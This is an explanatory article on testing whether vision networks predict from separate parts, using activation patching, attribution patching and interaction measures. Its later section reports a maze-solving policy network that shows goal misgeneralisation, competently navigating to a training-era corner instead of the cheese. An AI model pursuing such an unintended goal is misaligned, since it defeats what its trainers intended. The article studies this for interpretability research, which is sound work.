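# Do convolutional networks predict in separate parts? Evidence from activation patching and related methods

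## What would it mean for a vision network to predict in separate parts?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that sorts images, such as photographs, medical scans and satellite pictures, into classes. It passes each image through a series of layers, each of which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position. Training creates these detectors by adjusting the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. As a result, no programmer decides how the network organises its computation internally. When it labels a photograph "car", it may compute evidence from the wheels and the windows separately and then add the two, or it may match the whole picture against something that has no parts. Both designs give the same answer on ordinary photographs of cars, so accuracy on those photographs doesn't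 show which one the network uses.

### From pixels to probabilities

The input is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights, for example five pixels wide and five high. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces any negative result with zero. Repeating this at every position produces a two-dimensional grid of activations, called a channel. A layer has many filters and therefore many channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all of those channels as input, just as the first layer's filters take the three colours.

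In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues (2018) picture each layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channels. They studied GoogLeNet, a classifier with 1,000 classes. Its early layers respond to edges and its later ones to parts of objects. Among the later channels they found detectors for dog snouts and several for floppy ears, each responding most to ears of a different length and droopiness.

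After the last convolutional layer, a typical classifier averages each channel over all positions and computes one raw score for each class, the logit, as a weighted sum of those averages. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Almost every convolutional classifier thus adds terms together in its last step. That alone does not make its predictions separate, because a single activation in the last layer can depend on most of the pixels in the image. Each term in the sum may therefore already combine evidence from a whole object, such as a dog.

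### The snout and the ear

Dog breeds are a convenient example because a good judge of dogs could often name the breed from just the snout or just an ear. In the blog post announcing the GoogLeNet article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) describe how detecting a floppy ear raises the network's probability for "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Suppose another part of the network does the same with the snout.

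In this example, the shape of the ear is a *cue*, a property of the input that carries information about the correct output. A *component* is a set of channels, activation directions (weighted combinations of channels) or weights that an experimenter can change as a unit. If one component computes evidence for or against each breed from the ear, and supplies that evidence only when an ear is present, its output is a *conditional sub-prediction*. When the dog's ears are outside the frame, the ear component should contribute nothing, and the snout component's output should stay the same.

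Finding a snout detector does not show that a network predicts in separate parts. The detector might feed only into a later detector for complete dog heads and have no effect on the predicted breed unless eyes and fur are also present.

### Four organisations that give the same answer

Separate sub-predictions, combined late, are one possibility. It is close to what philosophers and cognitive scientists mean by a compositional system, which *Break It Down* (2023) defines as one that implements a set of discrete constituent functions with some degree of modularity. *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs* (2017) gives a stricter, mathematical version for images. Let X be the image, m a mask that blacks out everything except the snout, and φ(X) the activations of some layer. The representation is compositional if

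φ(m · X) = p(m) · φ(X)

where p(m) is the same mask, shrunk to the size of the layer. In words, the snout by itself produces the same activations that it produces as part of the dog. The paper uses the equation as a training target, an extra pressure that ordinary training does not apply. And the equation constrains activations only: a network could satisfy it perfectly and still combine snout and ear afterwards by a rule that needs both.

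The classic alternative to predicting in separate parts is matching the input to a stored template for the whole. *Break It Down* attributes to earlier critics the view that neural networks solve tasks by matching new inputs to learned templates, and treats the question as unsettled. A detector that adds up parts and one that behaves like a template can have the same positive weights and differ only in their bias. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) that responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wheels and windows each contribute 3. With a bias of zero, the detector adds the parts, so its output is 3 for either one and 6 for both. With a bias of −4, it behaves like a template, because ReLU cuts the output to zero for either part alone and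 the output is 2 when both are present.

A network might also rely on one dominant cue and ignore the rest. Training rewards correct labels, so if the snout is enough to get the label right, the ear may never come to influence the prediction.

The last possibility is shared features, where both cues affect the output through the same channels. Olah and colleagues found that the layer after the car detector spreads its car signal over channels that otherwise respond mostly to dogs, which they call superposition. This saves channels and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture. Shared features are the most awkward possibility for an experimenter, because disabling those channels would damage both the car and dog signals.

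Sharing can also cause problems in training. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) trained a convolutional network on images of three handwritten digits placed side by side to make a number from 0 to 999. The network had two outputs, one that identified each digit and one that treated every whole number as an unrelated class. In the ordinary dense network, the error on the digits stayed tied to the error on the whole numbers. The researchers had predicted that the whole-number task would disturb the features for single digits and so hurt generalisation, and a comparison with a network split into two parallel sets of convolutional layers supported this prediction. Because the experiment concerns two outputs that compete for one set of features, it makes sharing plausible in a breed classifier but doesn't show that it happens there.

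The table gives invented values for the "Labrador" logit minus the "husky" logit when an experimenter covers parts of a photograph. A higher value means more evidence for "Labrador" over "husky".

| Organisation | Neither cue visible | Snout only | Ear only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sub-predictions | 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Template for the whole dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Snout dominates | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
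| Shared features | 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Covering parts of the image can reveal a template or a dominant cue, but it cannot distinguish separate components from shared ones. Distinguishing them requires intervening inside the network. One way to do this is activation patching, which runs the network on one image while replacing chosen activations with those recorded on another.

### When adding evidence is correct

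It would be odd to expect separate sub-predictions if adding them gave wrong answers. The key assumption that makes the sum right is conditional independence. This means that among dogs of any one breed y, the snout's appearance a carries no information about the ear's appearance b, so p(a, b | y) = p(a | y) p(b | y).

Bayes' theorem gives p(y | a, b) = p(a, b | y) p(y) / p(a, b). Put the assumption into it, rewrite p(a | y) as p(y | a) p(a) / p(y), do the same for b, and the result is

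p(y | a, b) = K · p(y | a) p(y | b) / p(y), with K = p(a) p(b) / p(a, b)

K is the same for every breed, so its value follows from the probabilities having to sum to one. Bishop's 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* derives the formula for a patient with an X-ray image and a blood test, with a separate model for each. Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, a technical note for astronomers, extend it to N sources of evidence by multiplying the N posteriors and dividing by p(y) to the power N − 1. The first version of their note left out K because they had assumed that the measurements were unconditionally independent, and the probabilities then failed to sum to one. That assumption would be wrong for dogs too, because a floppy ear makes a Labrador's snout more likely.

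Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | a, b) = log p(y | a) + log p(y | b) − log p(y) + log K

Suppose that Labradors and huskies are equally common, that the snout alone makes "Labrador" 80% probable, and that the ear alone makes it 70% probable. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.12 for the Labrador and 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.12 for the husky. Dividing each by their total of 1.24 yields 90.3% and 9.7%. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, K cancels and the same calculation is a single addition. The snout contributes log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and the ear contributes log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, for a total of 2.23, which corresponds to 90.3%. The top row of the table shows these numbers, rounded.

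Dividing by p(y) avoids counting twice how common each class is. If 80% of the dogs are Labradors, a snout that leaves the probability at 80% provides no evidence, and neither does an ear that does the same. The formula correctly gives 80%, whereas multiplying without the division would give 94%.

Dependence between the cues causes the same sort of double counting. Bailer-Jones and Smith describe two students whose exam grades look unrelated until one learns that both may have been at a late rugby match the night before. In dogs, age could create a similar dependence, since a puppy has both a puppy's snout and a puppy's ears. In the extreme case, the second cue duplicates the first. Two 80% readings then justify only 80% confidence, but adding their log-odds gives 94% if the breeds are equally common. When the cues aren't conditionally independent, combining them correctly generally requires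 their joint distribution.

When cues are not conditionally independent, a trained network can partly correct for the dependence by giving each cue less weight, and its output will still be a sum. Conditional independence is therefore sufficient but not necessary for evidence to be additive, so we can't infer it from the fact that a network adds. Experimenters can control whether the cues are independent by constructing the images themselves, for example by training a classifier on blends of a handwritten digit and a pattern that both indicate the same label.

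### Why the unit of measurement matters

Effects that add in logits do not add in probabilities. If a network gives two breeds even odds and each of two cues adds 2 to the logit difference, the first cue raises the favored breed's probability from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it from 88% to 98%. Either cue alone would add 38 percentage points, so someone measuring probabilities would expect the pair to add 76, observe 48, and report a strong negative interaction, even though the cues' effects on the logits simply add. The second gain is smaller because softmax keeps probabilities from exceeding 100%.

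Another problem with having more than two classes is that raising the logit for "beagle" lowers the probability of every other breed, even when the evidence for those breeds has not changed. Differences between logits avoid both problems. Some tools already treat logits as sums. The *LENS Project*, a website that catalogues what the classifier ResNet-50 uses to recognise each class, scores a concept by its share of the summed logits over all the images assigned to that class. However, this share does not establish that a concept's contribution would stay the same if the other concepts were absent.

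### Additivity, separability and transfer

*Additivity* means that there is no interaction. Let f be the logit difference. The interaction between snout and ear is

I = f(both) − f(snout only) − f(ear only) + f(neither)

I is 2.2 for the template in the table and zero for separate sub-predictions. It is also zero for the network in which the snout dominates, because the effects still add up when one of them is zero, so the separate effects have to be reported along with I. Calculating I requires all four measurements. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a method that takes less computation, multiplying each activation by the rate at which the output rises with it. The article acknowledges that non-linear interactions could undermine such estimates, but considers the estimates well grounded between adjacent layers, where the relation is close to linear.

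*Separability* means that an experimenter can remove one component and the other still works. After the experimenter disables the snout component, the network must still classify breeds from the ear as well as it did before, and the snout must no longer affect the result. If the snout still has an effect, the experimenter has found only part of the mechanism that processes it.

A network can meet either of these criteria without meeting the other. Suppose a network computes evidence of 3 from the snout and 3 from the ear, and outputs the larger value. Disabling either component leaves the output at 3, so the components are separable. But their interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, far from the 0 that additivity requires.

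For the reverse case, let s and e be the evidence from snout and ear, both zero or more, and let two channels carry the mixtures 2s + e and s + 2e. The logit difference is the sum of the channels, 3s + 3e, which is additive. Disabling the first channel leaves s + 2e, which removes two thirds of the snout's influence and one third of the ear's. Removing a whole channel never eliminates one cue while leaving the other intact. An experimenter who works with directions could isolate the snout, because twice the first channel minus the second equals 3s, which doesn't depend on the ear. A failure to separate the cues may therefore mean only that the experimenter divided the network in the wrong way, and claims that features "cannot" be separated depend on which divisions the experimenter tried.

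*Transfer* means that the component has the same effect on inputs other than those used to find it. Some decompositions do not attempt this. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also groups GoogLeNet's activations into a few units that summarise one image, but warns that these groups would not work for another. Even a single channel can play different roles in different images. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. An experimenter who tested it only on photographs of cats could find it additive and separable on all of them and wrongly conclude that it responds only to cats.

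In a related failure, a network uses different components for the same job. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained binary masks over the weights of several standard architectures to find the subnetworks responsible for specific functions. They found such subnetworks, but the networks often failed to reuse them where the same function was needed again.

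## How does activation patching test whether predictions are separate?

Covering the wheels in a photograph of a car shows how much they affect the "car" logit, but not which part of the network carries that effect. To find that part, an experimenter can leave the photograph intact and replace one component's activations with those it has when the wheels are covered. If the logit falls as far as it does when the wheels are covered, their effect passes through that component.

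### Three runs and a fraction

The method needs two images that differ in one cue, such as a photograph of a car and a copy in which bushes hide the wheels. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure for language models, and it carries over to images unchanged:

1. In the *source run*, the experimenter runs the network on one image and saves the activations of the component under test.
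2. In the *base run*, the experimenter runs the network on the other image and notes the logits.
3. In the *patched run*, the network processes the base image again, but the experimenter overwrites the component's activations with the saved ones. Every later layer then computes its output from the altered activations.
4. The experimenter compares the logits of the patched run with those of the base run, and repeats the procedure for the next component.

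Let D be the difference between the logit for "car" and the logit for some rival class, such as "boat". The effect of the patch is D(patched) − D(base). Dividing it by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs gives the recovered fraction:

recovered fraction = [D(patched) − D(base)] / [D(source) − D(base)]

A value of 0 means the patch left the output unchanged, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to that of the source run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this measure, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes it as standard. The fraction can fall outside 0 to 1, for example when a patch pushes the output away from that of the source run. It also becomes unstable when the gap in the denominator is small. To avoid this instability, *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026), which uses a single-logit version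 on image classifiers, keeps only pairs of images in which removing the cue lowers the predicted class's logit by some minimum amount.

Either image can serve as the base. A *removal patch*, also called noising, puts activations from the image without wheels into the run on the image with wheels, and tests whether the component is necessary for the prediction. An *insertion patch*, also called denoising, puts activations from the image with wheels into the run on the image without them, and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the prediction.

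Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two images, so the choice of images determines what the experiment measures. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of altering a language model's input, swapping a key word for a similar one and adding random noise to that word's internal representation. In one experiment on factual recall, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as word swaps did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that normal inputs do not produce. Hiding wheels behind a grey rectangle may cause the same problem. For their main tests, Wang and Lu used datasets in which objects are pasted onto chosen backgrounds, so they could change the background while keeping the object identical.

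### What an experimenter can replace

The activations of a convolutional layer form a cube, so there are several ways to cut out a component. Patching a *channel* replaces one whole grid and tests one learned detector everywhere in the image. Patching a *position* replaces all the channels at selected places in the grid. With M equal to 1 at those places and 0 elsewhere, the patched activations are

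h(patched) = (1 − M) · h(base) + M · h(source)

Wang and Lu applied this patch at successive layers, always at the cue's original location. They found that traces of the cue began spreading to other positions while the patch could still undo most of the cue's effect on the prediction. In deeper layers, the patch stopped working. So if patching the cue's original position in a late layer has no effect, the cue may still matter, because its influence may have moved elsewhere in the grid.

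Patching a whole layer is usually uninformative. If the layers form a simple chain, everything after the patched layer is identical to the source run, so the recovered fraction is 1 whichever layer is patched. Whole-layer patching is a real test only where the network has parallel branches or connections that skip layers.

Finally, an experimenter can patch a *direction*, a weighted combination of channels. If v is a vector of length 1 that points in that direction, then

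h(patched) = h(base) + [(h(source) − h(base)) · v] v

The patch changes only the part of the activations that lies along v. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching a single neuron as the special case in which v lies along that neuron's axis. Choosing v is difficult. In the earlier example, two channels carry mixtures of snout and ear evidence, 2s + e and s + 2e, and twice the first minus the second isolates the snout. But a removal patch along that direction would remove only a fifth of the snout's influence on the output, because most of the change the snout causes in the two channels is at right angles to it.

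### Replacing, deleting and adding

Zero-ablation sets a component's activations to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching, partly because zero has no special meaning for most activations. In a layer with ReLU, a zero at one position means only that the feature wasn't detected there, but the later layers may never have received a channel that was zero everywhere during training. Zero-ablation also removes everything the component represents. In the InceptionV1 channel that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars, it would remove both signals, whereas patching between a car photograph and an edited version of it changes only what the edit changed.

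Mean-ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset. This keeps the activations at a typical size, but the average may not correspond to any image. If half the images contain wheels, a wheel detector's average is about half its usual response to a wheel. Using that average in an image without wheels would add evidence for wheels.

Activation addition, which researchers have used to steer a maze-solving network, adds a fixed vector to a component's existing activations. Patching also adds a vector, which *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) writes as t · δ, where δ is the source activation minus the base activation and t = 1 gives the full patch. Unlike the fixed vector, δ depends on the base image. If the car already has wheels, patching in the activations from a similar wheeled car changes little, but activation addition adds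 more wheel evidence. Activation addition can show that later layers respond to a direction, but not how much the network relies on it for ordinary photographs. Patching can have this problem too, because it can combine activations that never occur together in one image.

### Wheels and windows, worked through

Three hypothetical networks all give a "car" logit of 1 for an image with neither wheels nor windows and 6 for an image with both. They differ in the logit they give when only one of these cues is present. In this simplified example, the logits of all other classes stay fixed, so any change in the "car" logit changes the logit difference by the same amount.

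| Rule | Neither | Wheels only | Windows only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 0 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 − 6 − 6 + 1 = −5 |

Suppose each network has one component that depends only on the wheels and another that depends only on the windows, and later layers combine them by the rule in the table. A removal patch on the wheel component of the full image should then give the windows-only logit. An insertion patch on the wheel component of the empty image should give the wheels-only logit.

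| Rule | Patch wheels out of the full image | Patch wheels into the empty image |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6 → 3 | 1 → 4 |
| Both needed | 6 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Either suffices | 6 → 6 | 1 → 6 |

The output differs by 5 between the empty and the full image. Under the additive rule, the wheel component accounts for 60% of that gap whether it is removed or inserted. When both cues are needed, removing it accounts for 100% of the gap and inserting it accounts for none. When either cue is enough, removing it accounts for none and inserting it accounts for 100%. An experimenter who patched in only one direction could therefore conclude that the wheels explain the entire prediction or none of it.

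The disagreement between the two directions measures the interaction, which equals the loss from removal minus the gain from insertion: 3 − 3 = 0, 5 − 0 = 5 and 0 − 5 = −5. To see why, group the four terms as [f(both) − f(windows only)] − [f(wheels only) − f(neither)]. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for patching in language models, with "everything that bypasses the component" in place of the windows. It also shows that the interaction is zero if the later layers are linear over the range that the patches cover.

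The bottom row of the table shows zero because the wheel and window components each supply enough evidence for a logit of 6, so removing the wheel component leaves the logit unchanged. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a severe case of this masking in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Inserting one component that copies names raised the logit difference by 2.58 on average, more than inserting any of the other 143 components of its type. Removing it from the intact network lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop.

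Backup components in trained networks seldom mask the full effect of disabling a component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backup components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution, so the remaining 30% was still visible.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the comparison to sort a network's connections. Connections that matter only when removed belong to an AND gate (all inputs needed), those that matter only when inserted belong to an OR gate (any input suffices), and those that matter both ways belong to what they call an ADDER gate. The rule requires a cut-off for how large an effect must be to count. If the cut-off is effectively stricter for removal than for insertion, or the reverse, some ADDER connections are misclassified as AND or OR.

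### Why one patch at a time is not enough

The example assumed separate components, which is what the experiment is supposed to establish. Suppose instead that a single channel carries 3 for wheels plus 2 for windows, and that the "car" logit is 1 plus the channel's value. The experimenter replaces the channel's value in the full image with its value from the windows-only image. The channel drops from 5 to 2, and the logit drops from 6 to 3, just as the logit would with a dedicated wheel component. Both images contain the same windows, so the patch doesn't change the window evidence in the channel, and the experimenter can't tell from the result that it is there.

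A patch that varies the other cue shows that the channel depends on both cues. With the wheels-only image as the source, the channel's activation drops from 5 to 3 and the logit drops from 6 to 4. If the channel depended on the wheels alone, its activation would be the same in both runs and the logit would stay at 6. Testing a component therefore requires at least two patches, one that changes the cue it is supposed to depend on and one that changes the cue it is supposed to be unaffected by.

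This check also works when either cue is enough. That network might have two separate components, or it might have one detector that responds fully to wheels, windows or both. Patching the supposed wheel component with its value from the empty image leaves the windows-only logit at 6 if the components are separate, but lowers it to 1 if there is only one detector. The interaction is −5 in both cases, so measuring it doesn't distinguish them.

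Even then, the experimenter has tested only one component. To find out how two components combine, the experimenter has to patch each alone and then both together. In the full image, under the additive rule, the logit is 6 with no patch, 3 without the wheel evidence, 4 without the window evidence and 1 without either. If either cue is enough on its own, the four values are 6, 6, 6 and 1. Two channels that have nothing to do with cars would give 6, 6, 6 and 6. Only the joint patch distinguishes the redundant pair from the irrelevant pair, because the single patches leave the logit at 6 in both cases.

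Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran such joint experiments on GPT-2 small. Removing one component that earlier researchers had classed as a backup lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact network, but by 0.31 when the main name-copying components were disabled. Three other supposed backups had individual scores that suggested redundancy with the main group, but the joint patches showed that each had almost the same effect whether or not that group was working. A component's own score can therefore suggest an interaction without identifying the other components involved.

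*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions on one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes, and that researchers may have to search over sets of components. Such a search quickly comes to require a lot of computation. A network with 5,000 channels has about 12.5 million pairs, and testing pairs may not be enough, since a car detector with three sufficient cues would still work after losing any two. The interaction between components can also depend on activity in the rest of the network. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore repeats the four measurements with different sets of other components active, and records the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy for each pair. An experimenter who already has a candidate component for each cue can start with that one pair, and needs a wider search only if the pair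 doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut

Patching every channel of a network takes one run per channel for every pair of images. *Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once by assuming that the output changes in a straight line as the activations move from their base values to their source values:

effect of patch ≈ Σ (a(source) − a(base)) · ∂D/∂a

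The sum runs over all activations a in the component, and ∂D/∂a is the rate at which the logit difference D rises with a, measured in the base run. According to *AtP* (2024), the method can score every component with only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that also supplies the gradients in training. If the source activations are zero, the formula gives the product of activation and gradient that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses, but with the opposite sign. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes an earlier method that uses the same kind of product to trace circuits in vision networks.

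The straight-line assumption fails wherever a ReLU switches on or off between the two images. In the earlier car detector, wheels and windows each add 3 to the input, and the bias is −4. On the empty image the input is −4, where ReLU is flat, so the gradient is zero and the formula predicts that inserting both cues will have no effect, but the output rises to 2. On the full image the formula predicts that removing the wheels will lower the output by 3, but it falls by only 2, to zero.

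In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of attribution patching's error in language models to the curvature of the network downstream of the patch, and correct for it with second derivatives. Their correction assumes a smooth network, but a classifier made only of convolutions, ReLU and averaging is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the correction would add nothing.

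Measurements of the shortcut's accuracy vary widely. In a language model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation with true patching effects (R² = 0.27), though the method was useful for finding circuits. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one model that controls robots from camera images and text, and concluded that reliability depends on the model. The errors may be concentrated in a few places. In one test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* attributed 80% of the error to four components, which suggests using the shortcut to screen a network and true patching to check the components that matter.

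More fundamentally, attribution patching cannot test separateness, because its formula is a sum. Its estimate for two components in the same base run always equals the sum of their individual estimates, so the estimated interaction would be zero for all three car networks. The method can help find candidate components, but an experimenter still has to patch the pair together.

### Handwritten digits and adversarial photographs

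Most work on patching methods concerns language models. *Activation Patching*, a set of handwritten notes for a university course exercise, describes a simple version for images. Students must find which of the 64 channels in the last convolutional layer of a small digit-recognition network matters most for telling 7s from 1s. They run the network on both digits, copy one channel at a time from one run into the other, and measure the change in the logits.

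The exercise ranks channels but would be a poor test of whether predictions are separate. If this network, like most classifiers, computes its logits by adding up contributions from its last layer, the effects of the 64 patches would add up exactly even if every channel responded only to complete digits. To learn whether the horizontal bar and diagonal stroke of a 7 provide separate evidence, the students would need images that vary those strokes one at a time, and would probably have to patch earlier layers too.

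Rathi and Yu ran a larger experiment in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a 2024 student paper from Stanford. An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberate pixel changes that people can barely see but that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Rathi and Yu made adversarial versions of 256 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. GoogLeNet's accuracy was 74% on the original photographs and zero on the adversarial versions. They then patched every channel in the convolutional layers one by one, using the original photograph as the source and the adversarial version as the base, and computed the recovered fraction.

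Typically, one channel recovered far more of the gap than the others. For one image, the best channel recovered 21% of the gap, while the average channel recovered 0.2%. Across all 256 images, the best channel beat the average by 20 percentage points. The best channel usually differed between images, and 184 different channels ranked first for at least one image. When Rathi and Yu attacked a single photograph with 256 different target labels, 54 different channels ranked first for at least one label. When they attacked 256 photographs with the same target label, 87 different channels ranked first for at least one photograph. They concluded that no channel is universal for adversarial inputs and that the important one depends on both the image and the target label.

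They also searched for small circuits with a version of an automated algorithm that patches connected channels and discards those with little effect. Most circuits had only two or three channels, which together recovered 26% of the gap on average. Patching one circuit changed the prediction from "ox" back to "wooden spoon" with more than 99% confidence, but this result was well above average.

Some of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its evidence. Its significance test compares the largest effect among thousands of channels with zero, but the largest of so many values would almost always be positive. Patching also tends to favour late layers, because a late activation saved from the original photograph already incorporates all the undisturbed computation before it. This may explain why nearly all the channels with the largest effects were in the later layers, which Rathi and Yu take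 as a sign that attacks exploit those layers.

The design also doesn't settle whether the predictions are separate. Adversarial noise alters pixels all over the image, so the two runs differ in more than a single cue such as the wheels. Rathi and Yu also patched only from the original run into the adversarial run. Channels that restore the correct label only in combination would show no effect when patched one at a time, just like the wheels in the network that needs both cues.

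## What did patching find in a convolutional network that solves mazes?

Rathi and Yu could not tie a channel to a particular cue because adversarial noise changes pixels all over a photograph. Mazes avoid this problem because an experimenter can move one object without moving the walls. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) uses this advantage to study a convolutional network that guides a mouse to cheese.

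### The cheese and the corner

The network receives a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that actions leading to a reward become more likely. The mouse earned the reward by reaching the cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was in the top-right 5 × 5 region, so the way to the cheese was usually also the way to the top-right corner.

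When the cheese can lie anywhere, the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes, goes to the top-right corner in others, and reaches neither in a few. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the network still navigates competently but towards something its trainers did not intend.

The choice happens at the *decision square*, where the path to the cheese branches off from the path to the corner. Mini and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances:

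- the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese

The greater each distance, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. The effect of the last one, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, is surprising, because a mouse that has to walk around walls gains nothing from cheese that merely looks close. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness triggers the pursuit of cheese, but their evidence is thin. This distance correlates at 0.89 with the number of steps, and leaving it out of the regression lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. They also ran the regression on 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region. In three of them the straight-line distance had no weight, and in one its effect was reversed.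 There is much better evidence that cheese attracts the mouse more strongly when it is closer to the corner, near where it was placed in training. Leaving out the distance to the corner lowers the accuracy to 75.9%, and its effect had the same direction in all 13 networks.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels of 16 × 16. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, inspected the channels, and picked out 11 in which a region of positive activations moved with it. This shows that the layer contains the cheese's position, but not that later layers use it. To test whether they do, the researchers patched all 11 channels together.

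The patches came from two kinds of source maze, both with different walls from the base maze. The first kind had the cheese in the same place as the base maze, and the second had it somewhere else. If the 11 channels carry only the cheese's position, patching from the first kind should change nothing, and patching from the second should make the mouse behave as if the cheese had moved.

Across 200 mazes, patching in activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable action at a decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

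Mini and colleagues infer from the 11% that the channels also affect behaviour, weakly, through something other than the cheese's position. The walls are an obvious candidate, since they differed between the two mazes. Some of the changes may also have occurred because two actions were almost equally probable and a slight disturbance reversed their order.

The 40% isn't a success rate either, because moving the cheese often leaves the best next step unchanged, for example when both positions lie along the same corridor. A better benchmark would be how often the action changes when the cheese itself moves, but the paper doesn't report this.

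A second measurement gives the hypothesis less support. For 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random. In the right-hand column, the cheese could be anywhere in the source maze.

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
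| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese in the source maze matters for the cheese-tracking channels and makes hardly any difference for the others. But patching the cheese-tracking channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place still causes 70% as much disturbance as patching from one with the cheese elsewhere (0.88% against 1.26%). Mini and colleagues say the effect of cheese position is weaker than they expected and offer two explanations. The first is that they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on actions. That could explain why 0.88% is higher than 0.60%, but not why it is well above zero, because a channel that carried only the cheese's position would have the same value in both mazes, however strong its influence. The second is that the average gives equal weight to trivial changes in corridors and decisive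 ones at junctions. This is more convincing, since the contrast at decision squares is much sharper, at 40% against 11%.

### Moving the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues also set single activations by hand. They chose a square in the maze, found the corresponding position in channel 55, one of the 11, and set the activation there to +5.5. The mouse often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for squares far from the path between the starting point and the top-right corner.

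According to the team's online account, real cheese gives values of around 0.6 in channel 55, so the edit's value of +5.5 is roughly nine times the natural signal. The result therefore shows that later layers direct movement toward locations where channel 55 is high, but it doesn't show how much they depend on that channel when the cheese is real. Setting the whole channel to zero weakened cheese-seeking only slightly.

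To measure how well the edits work, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze and targeted every open square in turn. For each target they multiplied the probabilities of all the actions on the direct path and took the root that corrects for the path's length:

path probability = [π(a₁) · π(a₂) · … · π(a_t)]^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps and π(a) is the probability that the network gives to action a. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average path probability per step was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every step of a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the whole path without a wrong move about once in 6,000 attempts, compared with about once in 1,450 at 0.695. However, a mouse that takes a wrong step can still turn round and arrive.

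The small gain from editing ten more channels doesn't show that the channels are redundant, because the edits had different strengths, +5.5 for the single channel and +1.0 for each of the 11, and the researchers had tuned both for the best result. To learn whether the channels' effects add up, they would have had to give each channel the same edit alone and in combination, and measure logits.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits outside the 11 channels. That is plausible, because the edits left the other 117 channels unchanged. But some of the shortfall may also come from the edits themselves, since an artificial spike in one position only crudely copies the pattern that cheese normally produces. Patching the 11 channels from a run with real cheese on the target square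 would separate the two explanations, because it would supply the natural pattern in those channels without changing the other 117.

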